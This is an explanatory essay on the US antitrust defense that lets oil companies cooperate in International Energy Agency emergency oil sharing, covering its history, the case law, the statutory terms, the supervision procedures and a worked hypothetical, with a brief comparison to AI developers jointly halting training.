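# The US antitrust defense for oil companies in IEA emergency planning, and whether AI developers would need one to halt training together

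## Why oil companies needed legal protection to help in an emergency

Section 252 of the US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gives oil companies a limited defense against antitrust suits when they help the International Energy Agency (IEA) prepare for and respond to oil emergencies. Industrialized countries plan for oil shortages through the IEA. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on matters such as prices, customers and output. The IEA's emergency plans required rival oil companies to share information and move oil together, and without a defense they could have been taken to court for this in the United States.

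### The embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, as Israel fought Egypt and Syria, a group of Arab oil producers began cutting their output from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. They also declared an embargo on the United States, the Netherlands and four other countries to force a change of policy toward Israel. Richard Scott, the IEA's chief legal counsel for most of its first twenty years, writes in its official history that the benchmark price of oil rose from $2.59 a barrel to $11.65 on January 1, 1974.

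The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialized market economies, had a plan for its oil-importing European members to share scarce oil, but they never used it. The plan set aside fuel for ships and aircraft, then divided 90 percent of the remaining supply among the countries in proportion to their normal consumption. Starting it required a unanimous decision, and no government formally proposed one. Scott quotes Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, who explained that governments trusted the market to adjust, that some may have feared offending the exporters, and that the decisive obstacle was a lack of information. The OECD tried to gather data with a questionnaire during the crisis, with little success. European governments held about 70 days' worth of oil in stock but did not coordinate its use.

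That left the sharing to the oil companies. They divided their oil among their affiliates and customers, roughly in line with consumption. Shell's board called its principle "equal misery", according to the journalist Anthony Sampson. Shell tripled deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, and the Dutch ended up no shorter of oil than the average country. Within two months of the embargo, it was clear that oil was still reaching Rotterdam, according to Hellema, Wiebes and Witte's *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*. In the spring of 1974, Time's *Business as Usual* described giant tankers unloading there as normal, although the port was still officially under embargo.

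This worked well for the Dutch. But private companies were deciding how much oil each country would get, with incomplete information and under pressure from both producers and consumers. Scott points out that governments would normally have made those decisions. After the crisis, governments wanted a system of their own.

### The treaty, and two ways of handling a shortage

US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a joint energy group in a London speech in December 1973, and a conference in Washington followed in February. On November 18, 1974, sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program (IEP), which founded the IEA as an autonomous agency within the OECD. The treaty requires members to hold emergency reserves, have measures ready to restrain demand, supply information on the oil market and share oil in a severe shortage.

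The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982), a memorandum on the government's emergency powers, describes the sharing system, which is called allocation. It can start when one or more members, or the whole group, lose at least 7 percent of their normal oil supply. Each country then has a "supply right", which the IEA calculates on the assumption that the country will absorb part of the loss by using less oil and drawing on its reserves. A country whose own production and net imports together exceed its supply right must pass the excess to the others. The drafters had learned from the OECD's failure, so they let a finding by the IEA's staff start the process instead of requiring a unanimous vote, although governments kept some political safeguards.

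A coordinated stock release is simpler than allocation. Governments agree to put oil from their emergency stocks on the market at about the same time, and no formula dictates which country must give up a cargo to another. The IEA adopted this approach in 1984 as a supplement to allocation, and in 1995 its members agreed to consider it first. By 1998 no emergency had ever triggered allocation, according to the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998), a notice on the legal arrangements for US companies. But in 1975 the plan was allocation, which required far more from the companies.

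### What the companies had to do together

Oil companies ran the tankers and refineries and knew where the oil was. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977) that the treaty's drafters had found the companies' cooperation and expertise essential. Under the plan the IEA had drawn up by April 1975, about 30 companies would report their supply data and voluntarily redirect oil under the agency's guidance. Those companies handled an estimated 80 to 90 percent of international oil trade outside the communist countries. In an emergency, about 20 industry supply experts would work together in Paris to allocate oil under the direction of IEA staff.

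Suppose one company has a tanker bound for Rotterdam, a rival has one bound for Genoa, and the formula requires more oil in Italy and less in the Netherlands. The sensible course is to compare schedules and reroute ships. In a declared emergency, the agreement that US companies later joined lets participants arrange to use tankers, terminals and pipelines "without regard to ownership", to avoid split cargoes, needless long hauls and idle time in port. Each company has to tell its competitors what it is carrying, when the ship will arrive and perhaps who is waiting for the cargo. In ordinary times, companies could use this information to divide up customers or hold back supply to keep prices high, and a small refiner left without oil might accuse them of doing so. The Dutch buyer whose cargo went to Genoa can also sue for breach of contract.

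The Department of Energy acknowledges that governments and companies understood both dangers from the start. GAO was most concerned about the group in Paris, because its members would be competitors meeting to decide who supplied which market.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central US antitrust provision, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. Read literally, it would cover nearly any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

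Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The leading example comes from the oil industry. In the 1930s, large oil companies in the Midwest worried that surplus "distress" gasoline from independent refiners was lowering prices. They tracked the surplus, assigned each seller to a buyer within the group, and bought the gasoline at the market price. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), held that this was price fixing and upheld the criminal convictions. It made no difference that the companies had paid fair prices or were trying to correct what they saw as a market abuse. Courts generally also treat agreements between rivals to divide customers or territories as illegal per se.

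Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), a grain exchange allowed its members to trade grain on its way to Chicago only at the closing bid price once the day's session had ended. The rule directly restricted prices, but the Supreme Court upheld it after examining how the grain trade worked, why the exchange had adopted the rule and how it had affected the market. The oil companies in *Socony* asked for the same treatment, but the Court refused. Even under the rule of reason, companies that cooperate to relieve a country's oil shortage can't count that relief in their favor, because the court compares only effects on competition.

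Several parties can also bring antitrust cases against a company. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges or a civil suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases against the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue under federal law and their states' antitrust laws. Any person or business injured by a violation can sue for three times its loss, plus legal fees, which gives private plaintiffs a strong reason to sue even when no government enforcer chooses to act.

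The defendants in *Socony* tried to justify their program by arguing that government officials had encouraged it. A 1933 recovery statute allowed some antitrust exemptions, but only through a formal procedure that ended with the President's approval, and the companies had not followed it. The Supreme Court held that the knowledge or tacit approval of government employees could not replace that procedure.

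### *Hunt v. Mobil*: sharing oil with the government's blessing

A generation later, another group of oil companies took more care and still ended up in court. In 1970 Muammar Qaddafi's new government in Libya was forcing up its oil revenues by pressing companies one at a time. It would order a vulnerable company to cut production, extract better terms from it, and then demand those terms from the rest. In January 1971 the companies met in New York to organize a defense, and officials of the State and Justice Departments took part in the talks. Fifteen companies signed the resulting agreement at the State Department on January 15. If Libya cut one company's production, the others would replace the lost oil in proportion to their shares of Libyan output, charging only what the oil cost them, including taxes. Companies with fields in the Persian Gulf would supply additional oil to the smaller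 producers, or pay ten cents for each barrel they failed to supply.

The signatories made the deal conditional on the State Department supporting it and the Justice Department advising that it had "no present intention" of bringing an antitrust case. Both departments gave these assurances. The Justice Department did so in what lawyers call business review letters. Such a letter states what one enforcer currently plans to do, but it does not change the law or stop private plaintiffs from suing. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, in its published diplomatic records, therefore overstates the letters' effect when it describes them as having "exempted" the companies from antitrust restrictions.

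In December 1971 Libya nationalized British Petroleum's half of a large oil field, and the companies began sharing oil under their agreement. The other half belonged to three Texan brothers, Nelson Bunker, Herbert and Lamar Hunt, who also lost production when Libya began pressuring them. In March 1975 they sued the seven biggest oil companies and several others. They alleged that the big companies had restricted where and to whom the Hunts could resell the replacement oil, and had conspired to withhold millions of barrels owed to the Hunts. They brought these claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act and also sued for breach of the sharing agreement.

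In *Hunt v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the antitrust claims after a 38-day trial with 24 witnesses and a record of more than 7,000 pages. Judge Edward Weinfeld concluded that the dispute was essentially about contracts and left the contract issues to arbitration. In a later opinion in the case, Weinfeld (1987) counted 61 arbitration hearings, the last in September 1985.

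The companies won the antitrust part, so the case does not support the view that sharing oil in a crisis breaks the law. The Hunts were also parties to the agreement rather than outside customers whose oil had gone elsewhere. Still, the defendants took three and a half years to win, and they had to go to trial despite the letter from the Justice Department. The Hunts filed suit in March 1975, and on April 2 the government approved a first, temporary agreement under which US oil companies would help the IEA.

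### A defense is not an exemption

That first agreement was based on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, which at the time let the President grant limited exemptions from the antitrust laws. Those laws do not apply to exempt conduct, so a judge can often dismiss an antitrust prosecution or lawsuit over it early.

According to GAO, Congress wanted closer antitrust oversight when it passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975, so it gave oil companies a defense instead of an exemption. Under a defense, antitrust law still applies, and the government or a private plaintiff can still sue. The company must then raise the defense and prove that it kept to the terms of the statute. This distinction is easy to miss, and even the FTC, one of the agencies that police the arrangement, calls it a "limited antitrust exemption" in its summary of the act.

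A defense like this would not have stopped the Hunts from suing, but it could have narrowed the dispute, because the companies would have had to show that they acted under an approved plan rather than that their cooperation was reasonable. Congress added a separate defense against breach-of-contract claims, which addresses the problem of the Dutch buyer and the diverted cargo.

Companies that compete to train the most capable AI models, or frontier developers, could face a similar problem. If they agreed to stop training more capable models for a time, that training halt would also be joint action by competitors for a public purpose. US antitrust law might prohibit it, and the developers might need a defense like the oil companies' before they could safely agree.

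## How the section 252 defense works

The section 252 defense depends on steps that officials and companies take before any lawsuit. The Energy Department writes rules for cooperation. Under those rules, companies and officials draw up a voluntary agreement, which sets the general terms, and plans of action, which describe particular joint steps. The Attorney General has to approve the agreement and every plan before companies carry them out. If someone later sues a company, the company has to prove that it was doing what an approved document allowed.

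### What the company has to prove

Subsection (f) of the statute, which the U.S. Code prints under the title *International voluntary agreements*, contains the antitrust defense. Only businesses that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum products can use it. Such a business must prove that:

- it acted in the course of developing a voluntary agreement or plan of action, or to carry out one that the Attorney General had approved;
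- if it was carrying out an agreement or plan, the document specified the act, or the act was "within the reasonable contemplation" of the document;
- it complied with section 252 and the rules made under it.

A company helping to draft a plan doesn't have to show that an approved plan covered its actions, because no plan has been approved yet. For example, oil executives can meet under the rules to work out how they would reroute tankers in a shortage. If they start rerouting tankers before the Attorney General approves the plan, they are no longer just developing it, and the defense does not cover them.

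The words "reasonable contemplation" allow for the fact that nobody can list every cargo in advance. To keep plans from being too vague, the statute bars the Attorney General from approving one unless it describes the types of action companies may take, as specifically as is reasonable given what is known at the time. A plan that lets companies exchange cargoes within Europe would presumably cover a swap between two ships that nobody had in mind when writing it. It would hardly cover an agreement to stop supplying independent filling stations. Many cases between these two are open to argument, and the company must show that its action is covered. Until 1998 the action had to be covered by a plan of action. Congress then changed the wording so that coverage by the voluntary agreement itself would also be enough.

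The statute's compliance requirement makes no exception for small or harmless lapses, so a company could lose its defense for an otherwise approved act because it failed to keep a record. Under the companies' Voluntary Agreement, which the Department of Energy reprinted in 1998, participants keep their defense if a government official or the IEA fails to take a required step. A court would still have to decide whether the agreement can preserve the defense when the statute itself requires the missing step.

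If a company can't establish the defense, ordinary antitrust law applies, and the prosecutor or plaintiff still has to prove a violation.

### Who has to prove a bad purpose

A company normally has to prove every part of a defense it raises, but section 252 makes one exception. The defense does not cover acts "taken for the purpose of injuring competition", but the company's opponent has to prove that purpose.

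Suppose a small refiner loses its usual supply because two larger companies exchanged cargoes under an approved plan. To defeat the defense on this ground, the refiner would need evidence that the companies meant to harm competition, such as a memo proposing to use the exchange to drive the refiner out of business. Proof that the exchange reduced competition would not be enough by itself.

Section 252 differs from the rule of reason in that officials consider the effects on competition when they review the plan, and the court later decides whether the company followed it. This makes the test more predictable for companies, but the public has to rely more on the officials' judgment.

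The defense applies in civil and criminal cases. The *Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (1975) defines the "antitrust laws" to include the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act of 1914 (which covers mergers and certain sales practices), the Federal Trade Commission Act, older provisions on import trade, and a 1936 law on price discrimination. Subsection (f) adds "any similar State law", so a state attorney general can't avoid the defense by suing under the state's own antitrust statute. The definition doesn't include foreign laws, so a company with a complete defense in the US might still face a case from a European competition authority.

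### How officials supervise the companies

The Secretary of Energy writes the rules for developing and carrying out agreements and plans, and the Attorney General must approve those rules. Both must first consult the FTC and the Secretary of State. Since March 1976, companies have been able to get antitrust protection for their work on the IEA's emergency system only through this procedure, which replaced the Defense Production Act for that purpose.

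The Justice Department and the FTC take part from the time companies and officials begin drafting. Either agency can propose an alternative that would achieve much the same result with less harm to competition. The Attorney General and the FTC must receive the finished document at least 20 days before anyone puts it into effect. In a declared emergency, the Secretary of Energy can shorten that period with the Attorney General's consent.

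During those 20 days, the FTC tells the Attorney General whether it thinks the document should be approved and publishes its views in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Attorney General must consult the FTC but makes the decision alone.

Amending the Voluntary Agreement in 1998 took about seven weeks, even though the government itself wanted the changes. The Department of Energy submitted the amendments on July 7, and the FTC's chairman replied to the Justice Department on July 21. The Justice Department approved them, the notice appeared in the Federal Register on August 4, and the changes were due to take effect 20 days later.

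The Attorney General can review, amend or revoke an approved document at any time. The FTC or any "interested person", which could include a small refiner or a consumer group, can ask for this. Revocation removes the defense only for later actions, so if companies carry out a plan in March and the Attorney General revokes it in April, they can still use the defense for what they did in March. Approval also protects a company better than the Justice Department's letter protected the defendants in *Hunt v. Mobil*, because it gives the company a defense against anyone who sues.

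#### Meetings and records

A regular, full-time federal employee must be present at any meeting to develop or carry out an agreement or plan. In most cases a federal employee must also call and chair the meeting. Congressional committees may attend, and interested members of the public may attend and present their views. The Energy Department's rules, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *International Voluntary Agreements*, generally require at least seven days' public notice.

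Two exceptions make these rules workable for an international agency. Groups that the IEA has created can meet in private, under their own chair, because Congress could not expect a US official to run every meeting in Paris. A federal employee must still be present when US participants are there to carry out the agreement or work on a plan. The President can also close other meetings held for those purposes if opening them would harm US foreign policy.

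Officials normally keep a word-for-word transcript of each meeting. They can keep a less complete record when a transcript is impracticable or when the main participants represent foreign governments. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a record when two participants discuss carrying out a plan outside a meeting, such as by telephone. They must record who spoke, for which organizations, when, by what means and what they discussed, and they can agree which of them will keep the record. A call about travel arrangements needs only a brief note. For a letter or other written message, participants need only send the Energy Department a copy marked "Voluntary Agreement".

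Companies must file these records with the Energy Department within 15 days after the end of the month. In a declared emergency, or during a test of the allocation system, they have seven days from the end of the week. The Justice Department, the FTC and the State Department can read all of them. The public can read them too, but the government may withhold trade secrets, material classified for defense or foreign policy reasons, and anything that another statute protects.

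Congressional committees have stronger rights. Officials cannot use any part of section 252 to keep a committee's representatives out of a meeting or away from the records. Committees must also get access to a required transcript within 14 days, a deadline Congress added in 1979.

The Justice Department and the FTC also have a continuing duty to monitor what companies do. They can inspect and copy companies' records and use their ordinary antitrust powers to investigate. The Justice Department's own record-keeping rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *International Energy Program*, largely repeat the Energy Department's.

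According to the FTC's *tenth report to the Congress and the President*, this monitoring revealed that some companies had circulated IEA forecasts widely among their staff without limiting their use to IEA work. The FTC found no sign that companies had used the forecasts in running their businesses, but it recommended that only employees working on IEA matters see them. It also suggested limits on industry discussions of short-term market conditions. A company can obtain data properly and then let it reach someone who sets prices, and a federal employee at the meeting would not see that happen.

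Both agencies report to Congress and the President on how the arrangement affects competition and small businesses. Until 1995 they had to do so at least every six months. They now report as often as developments seem to justify.

### When the defense covers sharing oil

Subsection (l) limits the defense more tightly for the most sensitive activity, allocating oil among countries. The defense covers allocation only when the IEA treaty requires it during an "international energy supply emergency", which exists only if the President determines that the treaty requires allocation. A war or a doubling of the oil price would not be enough without that finding.

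An emergency period can last no more than 90 days. The President can establish further 90-day periods but must make a new determination each time, which the government must publish in the Federal Register. The power to share markets therefore expires unless the President renews it.

Companies can also use the defense without a declaration when they help develop plans or supply information to the IEA under the approved procedures. Since a 1998 amendment, the same is true when they help with a coordinated stock release or related government measures during an actual or approaching disruption. The amendment refers to stocks that governments hold or control, so it would not cover rival companies that agreed among themselves when to sell their own commercial stocks.

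#### Type 1 activities

Congress added another restriction in 1985, for what the statute calls "Type 1 activities", a term from a December 1982 IEA emergency manual. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) explains that in Type 1 transactions companies rearrange their supply schedules as they choose to meet a crisis, while in Type 2 transactions they interact with the IEA. Type 1 gives rivals more freedom to decide among themselves who will supply whom, which is probably why Congress wanted to review it first.

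The Secretary of Energy must send any plan approved after July 2, 1985, to Congress before either the antitrust defense or the contract defense can cover Type 1 activities. Congress then has 90 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs the President's signature or a veto override to become law. The defenses become available if the 90 days pass without such a law, or earlier if either chamber votes the resolution down.

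The count excludes days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days to a fixed date, so the wait can last well beyond three months. Officials would have to send the plan to Congress before a crisis, because starting only after tankers had stopped moving would be far too slow.

In practice the government avoided the problem by leaving Type 1 transactions out of the plan it approved. According to GAO, an early draft by the Justice and Energy Departments would have protected some Type 1 transactions, but officials had trouble ensuring that companies would report enough for the antitrust agencies to monitor them. After the IEA agreed to let some Type 2 transactions take place at any time, an alternative plan protected only Type 2 transactions. The two departments approved it, but it could not take effect until the President found that an emergency existed.

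Monitoring was also harder abroad because some countries had blocking statutes, laws that stopped companies from giving the US government information about their foreign affiliates. The alternative plan required companies to try to get those countries to lift the restrictions. US antitrust officials can require a company to keep records but may not be able to read records held by its affiliate in another country.

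### The separate defense for broken contracts

Subsection (j) gives companies a defense against breach-of-contract claims in any federal or state court. It applies if the main cause of the breach was work under an approved agreement or plan during a declared emergency.

If a seller sends a Dutch buyer's cargo to Genoa because the IEA's staff have asked for more oil there, the seller has a defense as long as the diversion is the main reason the buyer received nothing. The seller probably has no defense if the tanker had already broken down and would have missed the delivery date anyway.

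The contract defense is narrower than the antitrust defense because it always requires a declared emergency. Companies that advise on a stock release when no emergency has been declared have an antitrust defense but no special contract defense. The gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because governments supply the oil in a stock release and companies have less reason to divert cargoes they have already sold.

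Subsection (j) also has no special rule on the burden of proof, so the company would ordinarily have to prove the whole defense. The subsection applies only in federal and state courts and does not mention arbitration. The Dutch buyer might sue in Rotterdam, where a US statute need not control the outcome, or take the claim to arbitration, as the Hunts did with theirs.

### When the President can order companies to supply oil

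Section 252 relies on companies to volunteer, but section 251 lets the President issue a rule requiring oil businesses under US jurisdiction to do whatever is necessary to meet the country's allocation obligations under the treaty. The rule can set quantities and prices, and it can apply to oil that a company is shipping between two foreign countries.

The President must first send the rule to Congress, with a finding that the treaty requires it. An international energy supply emergency must be in effect, and the IEA must have activated allocation. The rule can last no more than 12 months after it reaches Congress. In its 1982 memorandum on emergency powers, the Justice Department explains that Congress had recently added the emergency and IEA conditions to prevent presidents from using section 251 in lesser shortages.

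The Energy Department has had a rule ready since 1979, titled *Standby Mandatory International Oil Allocation* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Once in force, it would let the department issue a "supply order" requiring a company to provide a stated volume of oil to a named recipient. The price would follow the going rate for comparable sales. The company would not have to comply unless the recipient had agreed to a way of settling disputes over the terms. The company would normally have five days to ask for a review, and the department would try to decide within 20 business days.

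A company that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $28,748 for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Deliberate violations carry criminal fines, and a repeat offender in the sale or distribution of oil could go to prison for up to six months.

Companies need an antitrust defense under section 252 because it allows rivals to agree with each other on how to move oil. Under section 251, a company can ship oil on the government's orders without agreeing on anything with a rival. Section 251 contains no antitrust defense of its own, so if companies that received supply orders met privately to decide how to share the burden, they would need the defense in section 252.

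A company that sends oil abroad may lose customers in the United States to a rival that sends none. The Justice Department cites a 1975 Senate Judiciary Committee report showing that Congress did not mean the antitrust defense to cover agreements on domestic allocation or prices, even if companies made them to repair damage from international sharing. The department argues that the President could order a limited "fair sharing" program under section 251 if that was necessary to keep companies cooperating. It is more doubtful that he could impose nationwide allocation and price controls. Companies that wanted the burden spread fairly at home would therefore have to ask the government to do it.

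### Whether the authority still expires

Section 252 was originally set to expire on June 30, 1979. Congress extended it ten times by March 1984, three times by only a month. Three of the extensions became law after the previous deadline had passed. The longest gap lasted about eleven weeks, from the end of 1983 to March 20, 1984.

These gaps could matter to a company because section 252 gives no immunity for acts after the statute expires. Before the June 1985 deadline, GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* reported that US oil companies had said they would not volunteer for the sharing system without the antitrust and contract defenses.

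In July 1985 Congress removed the end date from section 252, but a separate provision still made the act's standby emergency powers temporary. By May 1988 Congress was considering another renewal, and GAO testified on it in *Renewal of Authorities for U.S. Participation in the International Energy Program* (1988). Congress repealed the separate provision on August 8, 2005 (U.S. Code, 2014). The government's March 2026 printing of section 252 has no expiry date. Congress can still repeal the section, and the Attorney General can still revoke the agreement or a plan.

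### Three acts by two invented companies

In a hypothetical case, two US companies, Alder Oil and Birch Petroleum, have joined the Voluntary Agreement. The President has declared an international energy supply emergency. An approved plan of action lets participants exchange cargoes when the IEA's staff ask them to. To get more oil to Italy, the staff ask Alder to divert a Rotterdam-bound tanker to Birch's refinery in Genoa. Birch will deliver replacement oil to Alder in Rotterdam a month later.

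The companies then share their tanker schedules at an approved IEA meeting in Paris. Their supply managers settle the details of the exchange in a private telephone call. The companies also agree on a minimum wholesale price for gasoline in Ohio, because both expect to be short of oil at home. An independent refiner sues them over all three actions. Both companies are in the petroleum business, so they meet that requirement. The results of the other tests are as follows.

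| Test | Sharing tanker data at the meeting | The private call about the exchange | The gasoline price agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the companies developing or carrying out an approved agreement or plan? | Yes, carrying out the plan | Yes, because the IEA's staff asked for the exchange | No |
| Did the document specify or reasonably contemplate the act? | Yes | Yes, if the details stay within the plan | No |
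| Did they follow the statute and the rules? | Yes, if a federal employee attended and someone kept the required record | Only if they recorded the call in full and deposited the record on time | Good records would not make up for the missing approval |
| Does the limit on allocation block the defense? | No, the President has declared an emergency | No, for the same reason | The emergency does not bring domestic pricing within the defense |
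| Who must prove a purpose of injuring competition? | The refiner | The refiner | Nobody, because the defense has already failed |
| Is the defense available? | Yes, unless the refiner proves that purpose | Yes with a proper record, no without one | No |

The data sharing is the easiest to defend. The Energy Department would normally have to approve the types of confidential data that companies exchange, although the Voluntary Agreement relaxes this requirement in a declared emergency. Alder and Birch could also have shared approved data before the President declared an emergency, while they were preparing for one. But the defense for the meeting does not cover every later use of the data. If Birch's sales staff used Alder's schedule to find out which customers were about to run short and raised prices for them, Birch could not defend that as carrying out the plan.

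The private call is harder to judge. The absence of a federal employee doesn't by itself rule out the defense, because the rules distinguish meetings from other communications and allow participants to talk outside meetings if they keep a full record. If Alder's manager writes down the substance of the call and deposits the record on time, the call can meet that requirement. If both managers keep the call secret, the companies fail the compliance test, even though the same tanker goes to the same port. The Voluntary Agreement also requires them to report the exchange to the government. A long conference call among several companies would be riskier, because a court might regard it as a meeting and question the absence of a federal employee.

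The request from the IEA's staff also matters. If Alder and Birch had thought of the exchange themselves and carried it out without being asked, it would appear to be a Type 1 activity under GAO's description. A plan approved after July 2, 1985 could not protect that activity until the plan had been before Congress for the required time, even if the companies had kept a perfect record of the call.

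The defense does not protect the price agreement, even if the companies make it in Paris, on the record, with a federal employee in the room. The plan covers cargo exchanges abroad, and Congress did not intend the defense to cover domestic pricing. The companies might honestly believe that a minimum price would help them keep supplying gasoline to Ohio, but good faith alone does not give them the defense. The refiner has to prove a bad purpose only if the companies first show that an approved document covered the act. Without the defense, the companies face the per se rule that the Supreme Court applied in *Socony*.

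These answers come from the wording of the statute and the rules. It is unclear whether any court has applied the defense. It could not have applied in *Hunt v. Mobil*, because the companies shared oil under their Libyan agreement before Congress passed the act, and section 252 does not protect earlier conduct. No emergency had triggered allocation by 1998, so for more than two decades companies had no occasion to use the broadest part of the defense except in tests. A company relying on the words "reasonable contemplation" today may have to argue their meaning without an earlier decision to cite.

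## The 1976 Voluntary Agreement: how companies join, meet and share data

A court deciding what an approved document "reasonably contemplates" would start with the Voluntary Agreement, which replaced the temporary 1975 agreement in spring 1976. The version the Department of Energy reprinted in 1998 covers companies' work on IEA industry groups, planning and carrying out emergency measures, and supplying data. It does not cover acts that affect the production, refining, transport or sale of oil inside the United States, unless they are reasonably in line with the IEA treaty or an approved plan.

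### How a company joins

A company can join only by invitation. The Secretary of Energy first decides that the company's participation would serve the agreement's purposes and sends its name to the Attorney General, who consults the FTC before approving it. The Energy Department then invites the company in writing, the company accepts in writing, and a notice of the invitation and acceptance appears in the Federal Register. A company can also ask for an invitation, but it goes through the same checks.

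The department's rules for the arrangement, in part 209 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reflect this procedure. *10 C.F.R. Subpart A* defines any oil business as a "potential participant" and only one that has accepted the department's request as a "participant".

Officials control entry, so existing members can't keep a rival out of the agreement. But the department doesn't have to invite everyone who asks. The agreement defines oil companies as businesses that play a "significant role" in the industry, so a small refiner might not qualify.

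Large oil companies consist of many separate legal entities, any of which might own a tanker or sign a contract. A participant can therefore extend its coverage to its parent, its subsidiaries and other companies under the same parent, if each link in the chain of ownership is above 50 percent. It has to name each affiliate and explain why it should be included, and the Energy Department or the Attorney General can refuse. A joint venture that two companies own equally doesn't meet the threshold, which may be why Caltex, owned half by Chevron and half by Texaco, was a participant in its own name.

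The agreement had eleven participants in 1998: Amoco, Ashland Petroleum, ARCO Oil and Gas, Caltex, Chevron, Conoco, Exxon, Mobil, Phillips Petroleum, Shell Oil and Texaco. Exxon has since merged with Mobil, Chevron with Texaco and Conoco with Phillips, and BP has bought Amoco and ARCO. Today's participants are harder to identify. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2025), a notice of industry meetings in Paris, mentions "U.S. company members" without naming any.

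Participants promise to "endeavor in good faith" to develop plans and carry them out. They can take into account a lack of oil or facilities, government restrictions, and "economic or other detriment". A company that would lose a lot of money by diverting a cargo could probably decline without breaking the agreement.

### The Industry Advisory Board and the supply experts

Participants do most of their work for the IEA through two industry groups, and need approval from the Energy Department and the Attorney General to join either one.

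The Industry Advisory Board (IAB) advises the IEA on the design of its emergency measures, but the IEA makes the decisions. The IEA's governing board, on which the member governments sit, created the IAB early in 1975. Scott describes it as a body of nearly twenty companies, chosen to balance the biggest international firms against others, with some rotation. The companies send senior officials when the IEA calls a meeting.

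The Industry Supply Advisory Group (ISAG) is a team of supply experts who would help run allocation from Paris. Its members remain employees of their oil companies but answer only to the IEA while serving in the group. They analyze supply data, help companies work out offers to move oil, advise the IEA's allocation coordinator on which offers to accept, and check that companies do what they offered. The IEA first tested this arrangement from October 4 to November 18, 1976. According to GAO, one of the test's two main purposes was to evaluate how the ISAG, the IEA's staff and the coordinator would divide the work.

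The IAB also tried to reduce the companies' legal risks. The US defense for broken contracts applies only in American courts, and early in 1977 the board proposed an arbitration center modeled on one at the World Bank. As Scott recounts, governments refused to let companies bring claims against them there. The Dispute Settlement Centre that the IEA set up in July 1980 therefore hears only commercial disputes that arise during allocation, between a buyer and a seller of oil or between companies exchanging it. Both sides must consent in writing, so a buyer who lost a cargo could refuse and go to court instead. The center had heard no cases when Scott wrote in 1994.

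### What happens to confidential data

Allocation depends on figures that companies would normally keep from each other. When supplies are at risk, the IEA's executive director can ask certain oil companies, called reporting companies, to fill in Questionnaire A. It covers the current month, the two before it and the two after it. Each company gives its production, imports, exports and stocks, including oil at sea. The figures for future months include shipments the company has already scheduled, so a competitor who saw them could work out where the company was about to run short.

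According to Scott, about forty companies were cooperating in 1994, and they accounted for an estimated 70 percent of international oil supply. National governments collect data from the other companies. *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (Bamberger, 2004), which continues Scott's history, reports that companies outside the reporting group accounted for 46 percent of oil supplies in a 1995 data test, up from 39 percent during the Gulf crisis a few years earlier. The number of reporting companies had fallen, especially in North America.

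In ordinary times, the Voluntary Agreement lets companies exchange confidential data, or give it to the IEA, only if the Energy Department has approved that type of data in writing. Before approving it, the department must consult the State Department and get the agreement of the Attorney General, who consults the FTC. Each approval covers a category, such as tanker schedules, so a company doesn't need permission for each message. The company must keep a copy of any written confidential data it hands over, and the agencies can ask to see it.

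The Energy Department or the IEA must then combine the figures before passing them to other companies, so that, as far as possible, nobody can identify an individual company. Combining the figures hides less when the total covers few companies. If only two companies supply a small country, for example, each can subtract its own imports from the total to learn the other's. Combined figures are also too coarse for some tasks, such as rerouting a tanker. The Energy Department can therefore release company-level data if it finds this necessary to develop, test or carry out emergency measures, and the Attorney General agrees.

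The agreement also bans ISAG members from giving their employers confidential information about other oil companies. They can pass on only information that is needed for allocation or a test, or that officials have separately approved. Some exception is necessary because a company that has agreed to swap cargoes has to know when the other ship will arrive.

This ban has gaps. It applies to information obtained through the ISAG, and the agreement has no matching clause for the IAB. It covers only data about other companies, so it might not have stopped companies from circulating IEA forecasts among their staff, a practice the FTC later criticized. And a supply expert who spends two months looking at competitors' schedules will still remember some of them after returning to their regular job.

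### Meetings in ordinary times

Participants must normally give the Energy Department 14 days' notice of a meeting, stating the time, place, agenda and expected attendees. They must also say how many subgroups will meet at the same time, so that the government can send enough monitors. The department can accept shorter notice if circumstances require it. The statute's requirements for a federal employee and a full record also apply.

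Between meetings, members of a group can exchange written drafts and comments on a subject they have already discussed. If the US government sets up an industry group, the federal employee who chairs it also controls its agendas.

The November 2025 notice, for example, said that IAB members would join meetings of two committees of government officials on November 19 and 20, in Paris and online. The committees set the agendas, which included the state of the oil market, Russian oil, Chinese oil stocks and plans for an emergency exercise in November 2026. The companies would also meet online on November 13 to review the November 20 agenda. The notice appeared in the Federal Register that day, six days before the first Paris session, although the department's rules generally call for seven days' public notice.

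The Justice Department, the FTC and other US agencies could send people to these meetings, as could congressional committees and the European Commission. Their access matters because a briefing on current market conditions comes close to the kind of discussion the FTC once wanted to restrict. Everyone there hears the same outlook, and companies that expect the same shortage may raise prices without any agreement.

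Scott writes that the US procedures have at times burdened both the IEA and the companies. The rules in part 209 make staffing a little easier by letting the Energy Department delegate its duties to any of its regular full-time employees or, by agreement, to those of the Justice and State Departments. A US diplomat in Paris could therefore take on some of the work.

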